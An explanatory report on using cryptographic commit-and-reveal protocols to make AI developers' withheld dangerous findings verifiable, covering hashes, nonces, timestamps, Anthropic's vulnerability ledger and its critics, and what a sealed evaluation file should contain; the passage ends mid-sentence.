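# Commit-and-Reveal Protocols for Dangerous Findings That AI Developers Withhold

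## What a withheld finding is and what a commitment can show

A commit-and-reveal protocol lets someone fix the contents of a secret document now and prove, when the document is later released, that it has not changed. Cryptographers worked out the idea around 1980 for games between people who do not trust each other, such as a coin toss over the telephone in which one person seals a guess before the other reports how the coin fell. AI developers now face a similar problem of trust, with much more at stake. They tell the public that tests of their models have produced results they consider too dangerous to publish, and the public has to take their word for it.

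On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the companies say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share them, and that the public faces no immediate threat. The companies told the US government what they had found, but they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Three US agencies had already said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

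VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The claim that they found weaknesses and the claim that they could probably break encryption may describe the same result, different results, or one result and an exaggeration of it. Outsiders cannot tell which, and nothing in the joint statement would stop people from reinterpreting either claim to fit later events.

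Meanwhile, people act on what they believe. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged, cybersecurity stocks soared and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Being believed can help or hurt the developer. A company with a frightening result looks technically strong, and withholding the result makes it look responsible. But VandeHei also reports that the US government asked the companies to pause this line of work, and that it has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A developer therefore has some reason both to exaggerate its findings and to play them down, so its unsupported claims are hard to interpret, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

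### Three kinds of finding

In this report, a withheld finding is a result that a developer says it has but keeps back because publishing it could help someone do harm. The definition excludes results that a developer never mentions, since outsiders then have no claim to assess, and results kept back for commercial reasons, which are ordinary trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer's motive is safety or commercial interest. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, lists among its concerns that a company might cite responsible publication as a cover for protecting intellectual property.

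Withheld findings come in three kinds. A **capability evaluation** is a developer's finding, from testing a model, that the model can help with some dangerous task. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to a group of more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Nobody can check such a finding properly without running the model. It also becomes outdated quickly. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that did the testing, expected other companies to release comparable models within six to eighteen months.

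An **attack technique** is a method that works against a whole class of systems. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 appear to fall into this category, as does the quantum-computing advance that Google kept secret for fear of misuse, a decision that backfired, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. An expert can often check a technique from the written description alone, but that also means anyone who steals the description has the complete technique. No single company can repair the damage, because everyone who uses the affected mathematics has to switch to something else. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027, even after bringing the work forward by several years.

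A **specific flaw** is a mistake in one product that somebody else maintains. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines over the network. The maintainers can fix a bug like this, and once users install the fix, little is left to protect. Secrecy therefore lasts for weeks or months, whereas a technique may need to stay secret for years.

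One announcement can involve more than one kind of withheld finding. The claim about what Mythos Preview could do rested largely on the specific flaws it had found, and more than 99% of those were still unpatched when Carlini and colleagues wrote. When Anthropic withheld the flaws, it also withheld most of the evidence for the capability.

### Sealing a sentence

A *hash* is a fixed-length fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string of 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a string that begins ef537f25 and has no visible relation to the first. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards.

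People can still guess, though. Someone who suspects that the sentence is about a fox can hash a few candidates and compare. The committer therefore draws a *nonce*, a long random number, and hashes it together with the sentence:

commitment = SHA-256(nonce ‖ sentence)

where ‖ means "followed by". The *commitment* is the resulting 64 characters. The committer publishes it and keeps the nonce and the sentence private. That completes the first step.

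*Opening* is the second step. Months later the committer publishes the sentence and the nonce, and anyone can join them, hash them and compare the result with the 64 characters from the first step. The protocol relies on two properties. *Hiding* means that outsiders learn nothing about the sentence from the commitment, because they would need the nonce to test a guess and there are far too many possible nonces to try. *Binding* means that the committer cannot later produce a different sentence that fits, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same hash. For SHA-256, this takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, a 39-digit number.

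Unlike an encrypted file, a hash has no key, and no one can turn its 64 characters back into a paper. People do confuse the two. Years ago, Partnership on AI made the good suggestion that researchers who delay a risky paper could publish its hash, but it also suggested that they release "the key" when the danger had passed. Opening the commitment actually depends on somebody still having the file and being willing to show it. If the developer loses the file or comes to regret the commitment, it stays closed for good. One remedy is an *escrow copy*, an encrypted copy of the file that someone outside the developer holds.

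Hashes still appear to be a sound foundation despite the weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies have reported this month, though the evidence so far is indirect. The companies describe the post-quantum signature standard SLH-DSA as unaffected, and it relies on hash functions, including SHA-256. If a hash function does weaken, binding is more likely to fail than secrecy. When researchers broke the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, they learned to make two files with the same hash, which is far from recovering a secret file from its hash. As a precaution, a developer can hash the document again with a newer function, together with the proof of its old date, and have the result dated before the old function fails.

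A commitment carries no date, so the committer also needs a *timestamp*, which is outside evidence that the commitment existed by a certain day. Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta solved this in 1991 with a chain of hashes, and Decentralized Thoughts (2020) gives a short account of it. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can backdate a document without recalculating every later entry. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and prints the current hash in the *New York Times*, so a forger would also have to change the newspaper in every library that keeps it.

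A timestamp gives only the latest date on which a text could have been written. The sentence about the fox existed by Tuesday but may have been written years earlier. This suits the companies in the December case, which want to keep their discovery dates private. A commitment published now would show that they have the finding without revealing how long they have had it.

### What a matching hash proves

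Suppose a developer opens a commitment and the hash matches. It is tempting to conclude that the developer was right all along. That conclusion runs together five separate claims:

1. The document existed by the date of the timestamp.
2. Nobody has changed it since.
3. Its contents are true.
4. It describes something dangerous.
5. It is the only such document that the developer sealed.

A timestamped commitment supports claims 1 and 2 but not the others. The committed file may not contain a finding at all. Carlini and colleagues published hashes of unpatched flaws in April 2026 and acknowledged in a footnote that the files behind them "could be empty".

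Showing that a finding is true requires evidence that a competent outsider can check, such as a rerun of the test, a proof that experts have read, or an exploit that works on the real program.

The danger of releasing something depends on what people can already do without it. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, point out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. So the examples were real, but they were weaker evidence that releasing this particular model would be dangerous than they seemed. Schneier and Lie also wanted to know how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms, because a tool that reports thousands of false discoveries along with the real ones still needs skilled people to sort them.

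A developer can show that a commitment is unique only if there is a complete list of everything it has sealed. Without one, it could seal conflicting predictions and open only the one that turned out right. Ten yes-or-no predictions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a developer that secretly seals every combination will have one that is entirely correct. With withheld findings, the more likely abuse is to seal many half-formed attack ideas and open the one that another laboratory later publishes.

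A commitment has little value on the day the developer makes it. A reader in December 2026 who saw 64 characters beside the joint statement would have had no more reason to believe the statement, except the expectation that somebody would one day open the file and compare. Most of the protocol's value depends on how firm that expectation is.

### Who wants what

The developer wants to be credited and believed without disclosing the method. Partnership on AI mentions researchers who lose recognition for a discovery because they could register it only by publishing in full, and commitments solve that problem. The developer would also like the option of keeping a committed file sealed if it turns out to be wrong or embarrassing, but no one else has an interest in allowing that.

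Affected parties are the people who run or repair the systems at risk. They want an early warning that is specific enough to act on. It is obvious whom to warn about a flaw in a named product, but it may not be obvious whom to warn about a capability. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no vendor can patch.

The public wants to know whether to worry, and whether the developer was right to withhold the result. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was acting in good faith in April, but still complained that people had received "remarkably little" to judge its decision by. Some of their readers were less charitable, and one called the claimed danger pure marketing hype and compared it to OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2.

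An attacker wants the method or, failing that, a hint of where to look. Even knowing that an attack exists can help someone decide where to spend a year of effort. Attackers may also try to steal the file itself. VandeHei reports a fear among US intelligence officials that China could steal the companies' work on encryption.

The *registrar* is the body that receives commitments, dates them and keeps the list. It needs the trust of both developers and the public, and if it also holds escrow copies, it has to protect dangerous documents that any intelligence service would like to read. Few candidates are neutral. The National Security Agency (NSA), which received the December findings, has the technical skill. But it also breaks other countries' codes, and unpublished weaknesses in encryption help it do that, so it could have its own reasons to keep a finding secret.

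### Five questions for the design

Since these interests conflict, whoever designs a protocol has to settle the following.

- **What does the developer seal?** The *sealed file* is everything that the commitment covers: evidence, records, the identity of the model and a *claim statement*, meaning the precise, testable sentences that set out what the developer found. For a finding about a model, the file can include a *weight hash*, a hash of the model's parameters that identifies exactly which model it was. A claim statement as loose as "a weakness in widely used encryption" would fit almost any later discovery.
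- **What does the developer announce?** A bare commitment gives attackers nothing to work with and the public nothing to judge. Each word of explanation helps both.
- **Who may open the file?** An *opening right* can be the power to read the file, to publish it or to forbid its publication, and three different bodies could hold these powers. There is also *partial opening*, in which the developer shows some parts of the file and proves that they belong to it while the rest stays secret.
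- **What forces it open?** A *reveal trigger* is an event or date that obliges someone to open the commitment. It might be a fixed deadline, the release of a patch, or *independent rediscovery*, when someone without access to the file finds the same result.
- **Who keeps the register?** The *register* is the dated list of commitments with the status of each. A developer that keeps its own can delete an awkward entry, and outsiders will notice only if they have kept copies.

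## A register kept by the developer: Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

Anthropic's ledger of software flaws found by its Claude models is the fullest working example of commit and reveal for AI findings. It began as 15 hashes in a blog post and had grown to 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026. Anthropic does almost everything itself, from finding the flaws and sealing and dating the descriptions to keeping the list and deciding when to open each entry. The ledger is therefore a good test of how much a developer can prove without an outside registrar.

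### Fifteen hashes in April

When Carlini and colleagues announced Mythos Preview's results on 7 April, they could describe very few of the flaws, because maintainers had not yet fixed the rest. They printed hashes instead. Each is a 56-character value from SHA-3-224, which belongs to a newer family of hash functions than SHA-256. Each hash covers one document, either a written report or a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw). The list includes two attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and three reports on cryptography libraries.

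The files could be empty, so the value of the hashes depended on the promise to reveal the files. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the affected party. They did not say when they reported any of the flaws, so outsiders cannot work out when each document is due. For a flaw they reported on the day of the post, the deadline would have been 20 August.

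On 17 July the post still showed all 15 as bare hashes. Anthropic may still have been keeping its promise, because the 135 days had not yet run out for anything it reported after 4 March. It is unclear whether it has opened any of them since. One should have been easy to open, because it covers a report on a critical certificate flaw that had become public on the morning of the announcement. Anthropic (2026) has since listed at least two flaws that could fit that description, one each in the cryptography libraries Botan and wolfSSL. Outsiders cannot tell which of them the hash covers, if either, until Anthropic reveals the report.

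Carlini and colleagues also gave a slightly wrong reason for trusting the hashes. They relied on the difficulty of working back from a hash to a file, which keeps the file hidden but doesn't stop the developer from preparing two files with the same hash and choosing later which to reveal. Finding such a pair would still take about 2<sup>112</sup> attempts with SHA-3-224, so the mistake has no practical effect.

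### How the ledger works

On 22 May, Anthropic (2026) opened a public dashboard for the flaws it was reporting to open-source projects, with a ledger of hashes attached. The ledger uses SHA-3-512, which produces 128-character hashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) contains the rules.

Each hash covers a short structured text file about one finding. The file has fields for the project, the type of bug, the version and location of the faulty code, a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the problem. It also records severity ratings from Claude and an outside security firm. The file includes only the SHA-256 hash of any proof of concept, so Anthropic can reveal the entry without publishing working attack code. Fields that Anthropic did not fill in are marked as null. There is no nonce, so secrecy depends on nobody guessing the file's exact contents.

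Anthropic shows more of an entry as the finding moves along:

- Before it tells the maintainer, it publishes only the hash and a commitment date.
- After it sends the report, it adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
- When the disclosure window closes, meaning the time the maintainer has to prepare a fix, it names the project and the type of bug. It also publishes a "finding card", which normally includes the whole sealed file.

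Hashes stay on the list permanently. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn and keeps the hash and date. It may withdraw a finding because the finding was wrong, somebody already knew about the flaw, or an edit to the file produced a new hash and so a new entry. When two entries describe the same bug, Anthropic marks one as a duplicate. It also leaves its corrections visible, for instance by striking through an advisory number it published by mistake.

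Fixes have multiplied since May, but far more suspected flaws than fixes have been added to the totals:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suspected flaws, before any review | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

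The 5,087 reported flaws span 680 projects. Outside firms checked 1,862 of them before the maintainers received a report. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers without this check, and warns that they may include false alarms.

### Checking one finding

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WG9N02WM · libjxl* (2026) is the card for a flaw in libjxl, a library that reads and writes JPEG XL images. One of its encoders set aside enough memory for images with 8 bits per colour channel. When it handled an image with more, it wrote past the end of that memory. According to the card, the maintainer received the report on 9 April and released a patch on 30 June, and Anthropic opened the entry on 17 August. Someone who wants to verify it would go through these steps:

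1. Download the sealed file from the card. It has 15 fields, five of them null.
2. Make sure that the text is in the standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no spaces between the elements. The copy on the card has line breaks and indents to make it readable, and hashing that version would give a completely different result.
3. Compute the SHA-3-512 hash and compare it with the one on the card, which begins b76f0794.
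4. Look for the same hash in a copy of the ledger that somebody saved before 17 August.
5. Find out whether the flaw was real.

People are most likely to skip the search for an old copy of the ledger, but the comparison proves very little without it. The file and the hash come from the same website, so a match shows only that the hash was computed from that file, not when it was computed.

The sealed file has too little detail to show whether the flaw was real. It contains a title and two sentences of explanation, and the fields for the location, code version, steps to reproduce and proof of concept are all null. Claude had found the problem by reading the code, and nobody had yet triggered it. Better evidence is that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the finding and judged it a real flaw of medium severity, and that the maintainers released a patch. The card for a second flaw in the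 same library, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-3CJT2BP4 · libjxl* (2026), gives the same patch date and links to version 0.12.0, so a programmer could look for the repair there.

A commitment can be useless even when the evidence for the finding is strong. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-6SNS6KMP · gitoxidelabs/gitoxide* (2026) concerns a flaw in gitoxide, a version of the code-management tool Git, that let a malicious repository run commands on a user's computer. The card reproduces the code that fixed the flaw and links to the maintainers' advisory, so a reader can check the sealed explanation against the fix in detail. But the maintainers released the fix on 24 April. Anthropic dates its commitment to 8 May and the opening to 20 May, two days before the ledger went online. The public therefore could not have seen the hash while the finding was still secret.

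Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026) describes a flaw in a data-compression library. Both its evidence and its commitment are weak. The sealed description is a single sentence, and the commitment is dated 13 days after the patch, when anyone who had read the patch could have written that sentence.

### Who dates the entries

All these dates come from Anthropic. According to a note above the ledger, "Date committed" comes from the company's records and "can be earlier than the date the hash was computed". It can also be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public. When the ledger launched in May, Anthropic described it as a way to prove when it made each commitment. In its newer wording, the company says only that readers can check the details it publishes later against the hashes, which is more accurate.

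Anthropic dates its commitment for the libjxl finding to 9 April at 11:49 Pacific time. The cards for the other libjxl flaw and for c-blosc2 give the same minute, which suggests that Anthropic processed them as a batch. The ledger did not go online until 22 May, so only Anthropic's records support the April date. If somebody saved a copy of the ledger on 22 May and it contains the hash, they can prove that the file existed 39 days before the patch.

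The opening dates have a similar problem. Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the ledger closely, noted in early September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had updated it only in two large batches. A finding's stated reveal date therefore did not match the day it first appeared in the ledger.

Anthropic publishes a checksum with each snapshot of the dashboard, a SHA-3-512 hash of all the data behind the page. Only someone who had saved the old checksum could use it to detect a change to an old snapshot, because Anthropic could replace the data and the checksum together. Anthropic does not say that each checksum incorporates the previous one, as the entries in Haber and Stornetta's chain do.

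An *append-only log* would fix most of this. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log's operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. That value depends on every entry, and the operator signs it along with the number of entries. When the log grows, the operator publishes a new value and a short proof that the new list begins with the old one, unchanged. The proofs stay small as the log grows. In a log of 7,349 entries, proving that a particular entry is included takes at most 13 hashes.

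The log also needs *witnesses*, outsiders who keep the latest signed value. Each time the operator publishes a new one, they check the proof and add their own dated signature. Universities, competing AI companies or security organisations could do this for Anthropic's ledger without learning anything about the flaws, because they would handle only hashes. With several independent witnesses, Anthropic could not, without their help, backdate an entry that it added after a patch, quietly drop an entry or show different lists to different people. Witnesses could not tell whether the sealed files were empty, but with very little work they would ensure that Anthropic no longer controlled the dates.

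So far, outsiders have done a little of this work without being asked. The day after the launch, Coopersmith (2026) copied the opening figures into *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public mailing list about open-source security. Garrity's regular counts are another record that Anthropic cannot edit. But both preserve only totals, and checking an individual finding requires the old hashes.

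### What it takes to get onto the list

Anthropic has also changed its rule for adding entries. According to an earlier text, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger*, the company published a hash immediately after an outside security firm had validated the finding. The ledger now covers findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, whether or not a firm has looked at them.

Both rules have advantages. Outside validation can take months, and if someone else found the flaw before Anthropic had published a commitment, Anthropic would struggle to show that it already knew. Sealing early avoids that problem. But under the old rule a hash meant that an independent expert had examined the finding, and now it means only that Anthropic thought the finding worth reporting. Unchecked reports can be poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic.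 According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Stenberg analysed 34 of them and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

A looser rule also makes it easier to seal many guesses and open only the good ones. The ledger gives some protection because abandoned guesses would stay on it as withdrawn entries, but honest work also produces withdrawn entries. By November Anthropic had marked 419 entries as withdrawn and 1,654 as duplicates, together 28% of the ledger. For any entry it marked before opening, readers see only a hash and a date, and cannot tell a corrected typing error from a finding that was wrong. Anthropic could help by giving a reason for every withdrawal, even when the finding has to stay secret.

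### What VulnCheck found

VulnCheck began criticizing the ledger soon after its launch. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it had not changed for almost three weeks. It showed 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories, and ten findings had passed the company's 90-day limit without being opened. The disclosure policy was also confusing. In one passage, Anthropic aimed to publish after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. Garrity also noticed that the ledger left out CVE-2026-4747, a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that was prominent in the April announcement. (A CVE number is a flaw's entry in the standard public catalogue.) The November dashboard includes the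 flaw.

By September, Garrity had identified 18 opened findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is to be expected when thousands of suspected flaws wait in a queue while other people search the same code.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave the harshest assessment. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck calculated that since September Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws to its total but marked only 15 more as fixed, for a total of 217 fixes. It also asked how Anthropic could claim that 94.2% of its findings were real when it had withdrawn so many or marked them as duplicates.

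Some of this criticism is based on a misreading. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and pointed out that maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws, of which only 217 had the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 94.2% applies only to findings that outside firms have reviewed, about 17% of the total, and by Anthropic's definition a duplicate of a real bug still counts as real. VulnCheck's report gives the number of duplicates as both 1,654 and 1,670. The smaller figure is probably right, because it fits Poireault's breakdown, in which 217 fixed, 4,866 reported, 193 not yet reported, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates add up to 7,349.

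The slow pace of opening is harder to explain. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May, and by 2 November all of them were more than 90 plus 45 days old. Yet the ledger had only 217 entries marked "fixed", which appear to be roughly the ones that Anthropic has opened. That is fewer than even the 467 findings that had gone through outside firms by May. Extensions, withdrawals and merged duplicates may account for much of the gap, but Anthropic does not publish enough about individual entries for anyone to check.

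Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment, but it has explained why reports are slow to go out. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws by October and had enough people to review only about 6,000. A shortage of reviewers does not explain a delay in opening findings that have already been reviewed, reported and patched. Anthropic has also been open about some of its bookkeeping problems. When its November update reported lower totals than October's in three categories, the company explained that many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

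### Why software flaws suit a self-kept register

Even with these faults, the ledger has made Anthropic easier to hold to account. Garrity used it to compare Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that high. Because the sealed files include Claude's rating, Anthropic cannot lower it later without the file failing to match its commitment. But a register kept by the developer proves when an entry was made only to people who have an old copy, and it cannot prove that the developer listed everything it found.

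These weaknesses matter less for software flaws. Each flaw has a maintainer who receives the report in private and has no reason to protect Anthropic's reputation. If the report is wrong, the maintainer can say so publicly, as Stenberg did. Everyone else can then examine the patch, which comes from people Anthropic does not control. A customary deadline also let Garrity count ten late findings within weeks of the launch. Because there are many flaws, a reader who doubts the ledger can pick a few opened entries at random and compare them with the code.

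Most other withheld findings lack this support. If Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a hash of their work on encryption in December, only the companies and whichever officials had seen the work could have confirmed what was in the files. No single patch will ever show that the companies were right, and there is no customary date for opening the files. With so little outside evidence, the developer would have to seal much more than the two sentences Anthropic sealed about libjxl.

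## What belongs in the sealed file

A developer can decide what to seal by imagining how a sceptic would read the file after it is opened and the hash matches. If the sceptic could fairly say that the claim would have fitted almost anything, the commitment proves only that the developer once wrote something down.

Suppose a developer has tested a model, M, on a dangerous kind of laboratory work and withheld the result. It could seal this sentence:

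> Model M can give meaningful help with dangerous biological work.

A sealed claim that a model can help would be true both of a model that explains a textbook to a student and of one that guides an amateur through a whole project. The developer can open the file and claim to have predicted any accident that happens somewhere in the next five years, or point out that help is not the same as harm if there isn't one.

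A precise version is longer. The numbers here are invented, and the square brackets stand for details that a real file would contain:

> Between [date] and [date] we gave model M, with its refusal training removed, all 60 questions in task set [T]. Each question asks for the error in a written procedure for [class of laboratory work]. M could search the web and write up to [N] words per answer. It averaged 71% over 8 complete runs (95% confidence interval 66–76%). Twelve people with doctorates in [field], with web access but no AI, averaged 58% (51–65%). Before the test we decided that a score above 65% would count as evidence of expert skill at [step], and a score below 45% as evidence against it. We conclude that M has this skill, but not that it can help a beginner complete [whole task]. A rerun under the same conditions that averaged below 60% would refute the conclusion that M has this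 skill.

A sceptic can still object that the questions were too easy or the twelve people were badly chosen, but the objection now has to be specific.

When developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, they tend to leave out what evidence would have changed their conclusion. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that asks developers to state this, and to say whether they registered it in advance, either publicly or with a credible outsider. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on three leading models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion.

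A developer can easily register its thresholds with a commitment: it seals them before the test and seals the results afterwards. It could still cheat by running the test privately first and sealing thresholds that it knows the model will pass. An outside evaluator can prevent this by supplying the questions only after the developer has sealed the thresholds.

A claim about an attack technique needs the same precision. The claim statement should name the algorithm and key size, the number of operations and amount of memory the attack needs, the largest case the developer has run, and any step the developer has assumed but not proved. VandeHei reported that Anthropic and OpenAI believe they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power. Anyone with enough computing power could do that by trying every key, so the claim means little without a figure for how much computing power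 is needed.

### The rest of the file

The claim statement records what the developer asserted. An expert needs the rest of the file to judge whether it was right. Each part answers a different objection:

| Part of the file | What a sceptic could say if it were missing |
|---|---|
| Claim statement | You could have meant anything. |
| Dates of the test | You kept testing until you liked the answer. |
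| Test protocol | The format of the test produced the result. |
| Task set | The questions had little to do with the danger. |
| Raw outputs | The model's answers did not deserve those marks. |
| Grading | The grader was too generous. |
| Human baseline | Any graduate student would have scored as well. |
| Elicitation effort | You hardly tried to get the model's best work, or you helped it more than any attacker could. |
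| Negative results | You ran ten tests and kept one. |
| Known doubts | Your own staff did not believe it. |
| Signatures | Nobody competent has put their name to this. |

The file also has to identify the exact model, for which a weight hash is the best tool.

STREAM is a good checklist for most of these parts. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to draft it. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as readers can see that the design was bad. Clear reporting is a sensible aim for a sealed file too, since a commitment cannot improve the test.

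The comparison by Reed and colleagues shows why a sealed file should specify which version of a test was used. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as the earlier model o1. In that version, the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which the model must find every right answer, and o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%. If OpenAI had sealed only "59%, no improvement", the file would have been accurate but badly misleading.

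The report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The report on Claude Opus 4 cited a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

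*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it tools, better prompts or several attempts. The file should record the elicitation settings as well as the hours of effort, because developers often omit the settings when they publish results. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer* draws on a large collection of published benchmark results, 78% of which lack at least one detail of the set-up, most often the permitted length of the output. When another AI model grades the answers, the file should record the grading with similar care. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders recognise models from their own family and mark them more generously. The file should include the raw outputs, the grader's instructions and every individual mark so that someone else can grade the answers again.

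Developers have the least incentive to include negative results and doubts. STREAM asks for the results under other test conditions and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. Its model answer describes a hypothetical safety team in which three of eight members dissent, each for a different reason. In a sealed file, dissenters could write and sign their own statements. If a former employee later describes an objection that is missing from the file, everyone will be able to see that the developer left it out.

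Signatures are now rare. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the three vendors it examined cryptographically signs its evaluation results. Each signatory should also state what they checked, because a name alone can mislead. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers' reports often mention outside evaluators in general terms and give few details of their methods. To avoid being quoted out of context, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where it can do so safely, and corrects it if it finds mistakes. An evaluator could put a similar statement in the sealed file. The timestamp also protects the signatures, because someone who breaks the signature scheme in 2028 still cannot add a forged signature to a file that the developer sealed in 2026.

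Much of this material is too dangerous to publish. STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement in the public report. Readers then have to trust that the independent party saw the right documents. Commitments could strengthen this arrangement with little extra work. If the party's statement quotes the commitment, anyone can check, when the file is opened, that the party and the public were given the same file.

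### Guessing the contents

Standard forms make claims precise, but they also make them easy to guess. Suppose a developer always seals its results in one sentence with four blanks, for the model, the risk rating, the date and the score. An outsider who knows the form can count the possible sentences:

3 models × 5 ratings × 365 dates × 100 scores = 547,500

An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in about a second and see which one matches the commitment.

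A stronger hash function would not help. A comment in NIST's *fips202 initial public comments 2023* (2023) points out that a hash can hide a message only to the extent that the message is unpredictable. SHA3-224 nominally gives 224 bits of protection against someone recovering the file from its hash, but if the file contains one of 547,500 possible sentences, the protection is only about 19 bits.

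The developer can prevent this by putting a random 256-bit nonce in front of the sentence before hashing. The attacker then has to try each of the 547,500 sentences with every possible nonce, and there are 2<sup>256</sup> nonces, far too many for any computer to search. The developer has to draw the nonce from a secure random generator. Nobody can open the commitment without it, so the developer has to keep it as carefully as the file and should include it in the escrow copy.

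Free text is harder to guess than a form. Anthropic's ledger relies on this, but a developer should not, because language models are good at guessing what someone wrote.

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, faced the guessing problem when trying to publish tests of dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers. Experts write questions with short answers and hash each answer together with its question. An auditor, who sees the answers only as hashes, sends the questions to the other experts, keeps the questions on which the hashed answers agree, and publishes them with the hashes. Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers the same way, and count the matches.

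Bricman cannot use a secret nonce, because people who already know an answer must be able to check it. Without one, anyone can also test guesses. He slows them down with a hash function designed to take about a minute on one processor core. At that speed, testing the 547,500 sentences would take 380 days on one core, or about nine hours on a thousand. That may discourage a casual attacker, but not a government. A language model can shorten the search by ranking the likely answers first. A developer sealing a finding does not want outsiders to test guesses at all, so it should use a secret nonce.

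Hashmarks also require answers to match exactly, because changing one character produces a completely different hash. They therefore work for the standard name of a chemical but not for a plan or an explanation. The questions remain readable and may draw attention to a dangerous subject. A developer can also lie about its score, though Bricman hoped that cryptographic proofs might eventually fix this.

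### Two documents with the same hash

The nonce keeps outsiders from learning what is in the file. Binding prevents the developer from substituting a different file later, even though the developer chooses both the file and the nonce and has time to prepare.

If a developer publishes only the first eight characters of the hash and later regrets what it sealed, it could replace the document with another that produces the same eight characters. Those characters have about 4.3 billion possible values, so the developer would have to try roughly 4.3 billion versions to find a match.

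A developer that plans ahead can cheat with far less computation. Before publishing anything, it writes two documents, one stating that the model has the skill and the other that it does not. It makes 65,536 versions of each by changing the nonce, then hashes all 131,072. Pairing every version of one document with every version of the other gives 65,536 × 65,536, or about 4.3 billion, pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares a hash is about 63%. If a pair does, the developer publishes that hash, waits, and opens whichever document suits it.

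Cryptographers call the difficulty of finding an input for a given hash *pre-image resistance*, and the difficulty of finding any two inputs with the same hash *collision resistance*. Binding needs collision resistance, because a dishonest developer gets to choose both inputs. The strengths listed in NIST's *Hash Functions* show how much easier it is to find a pair:

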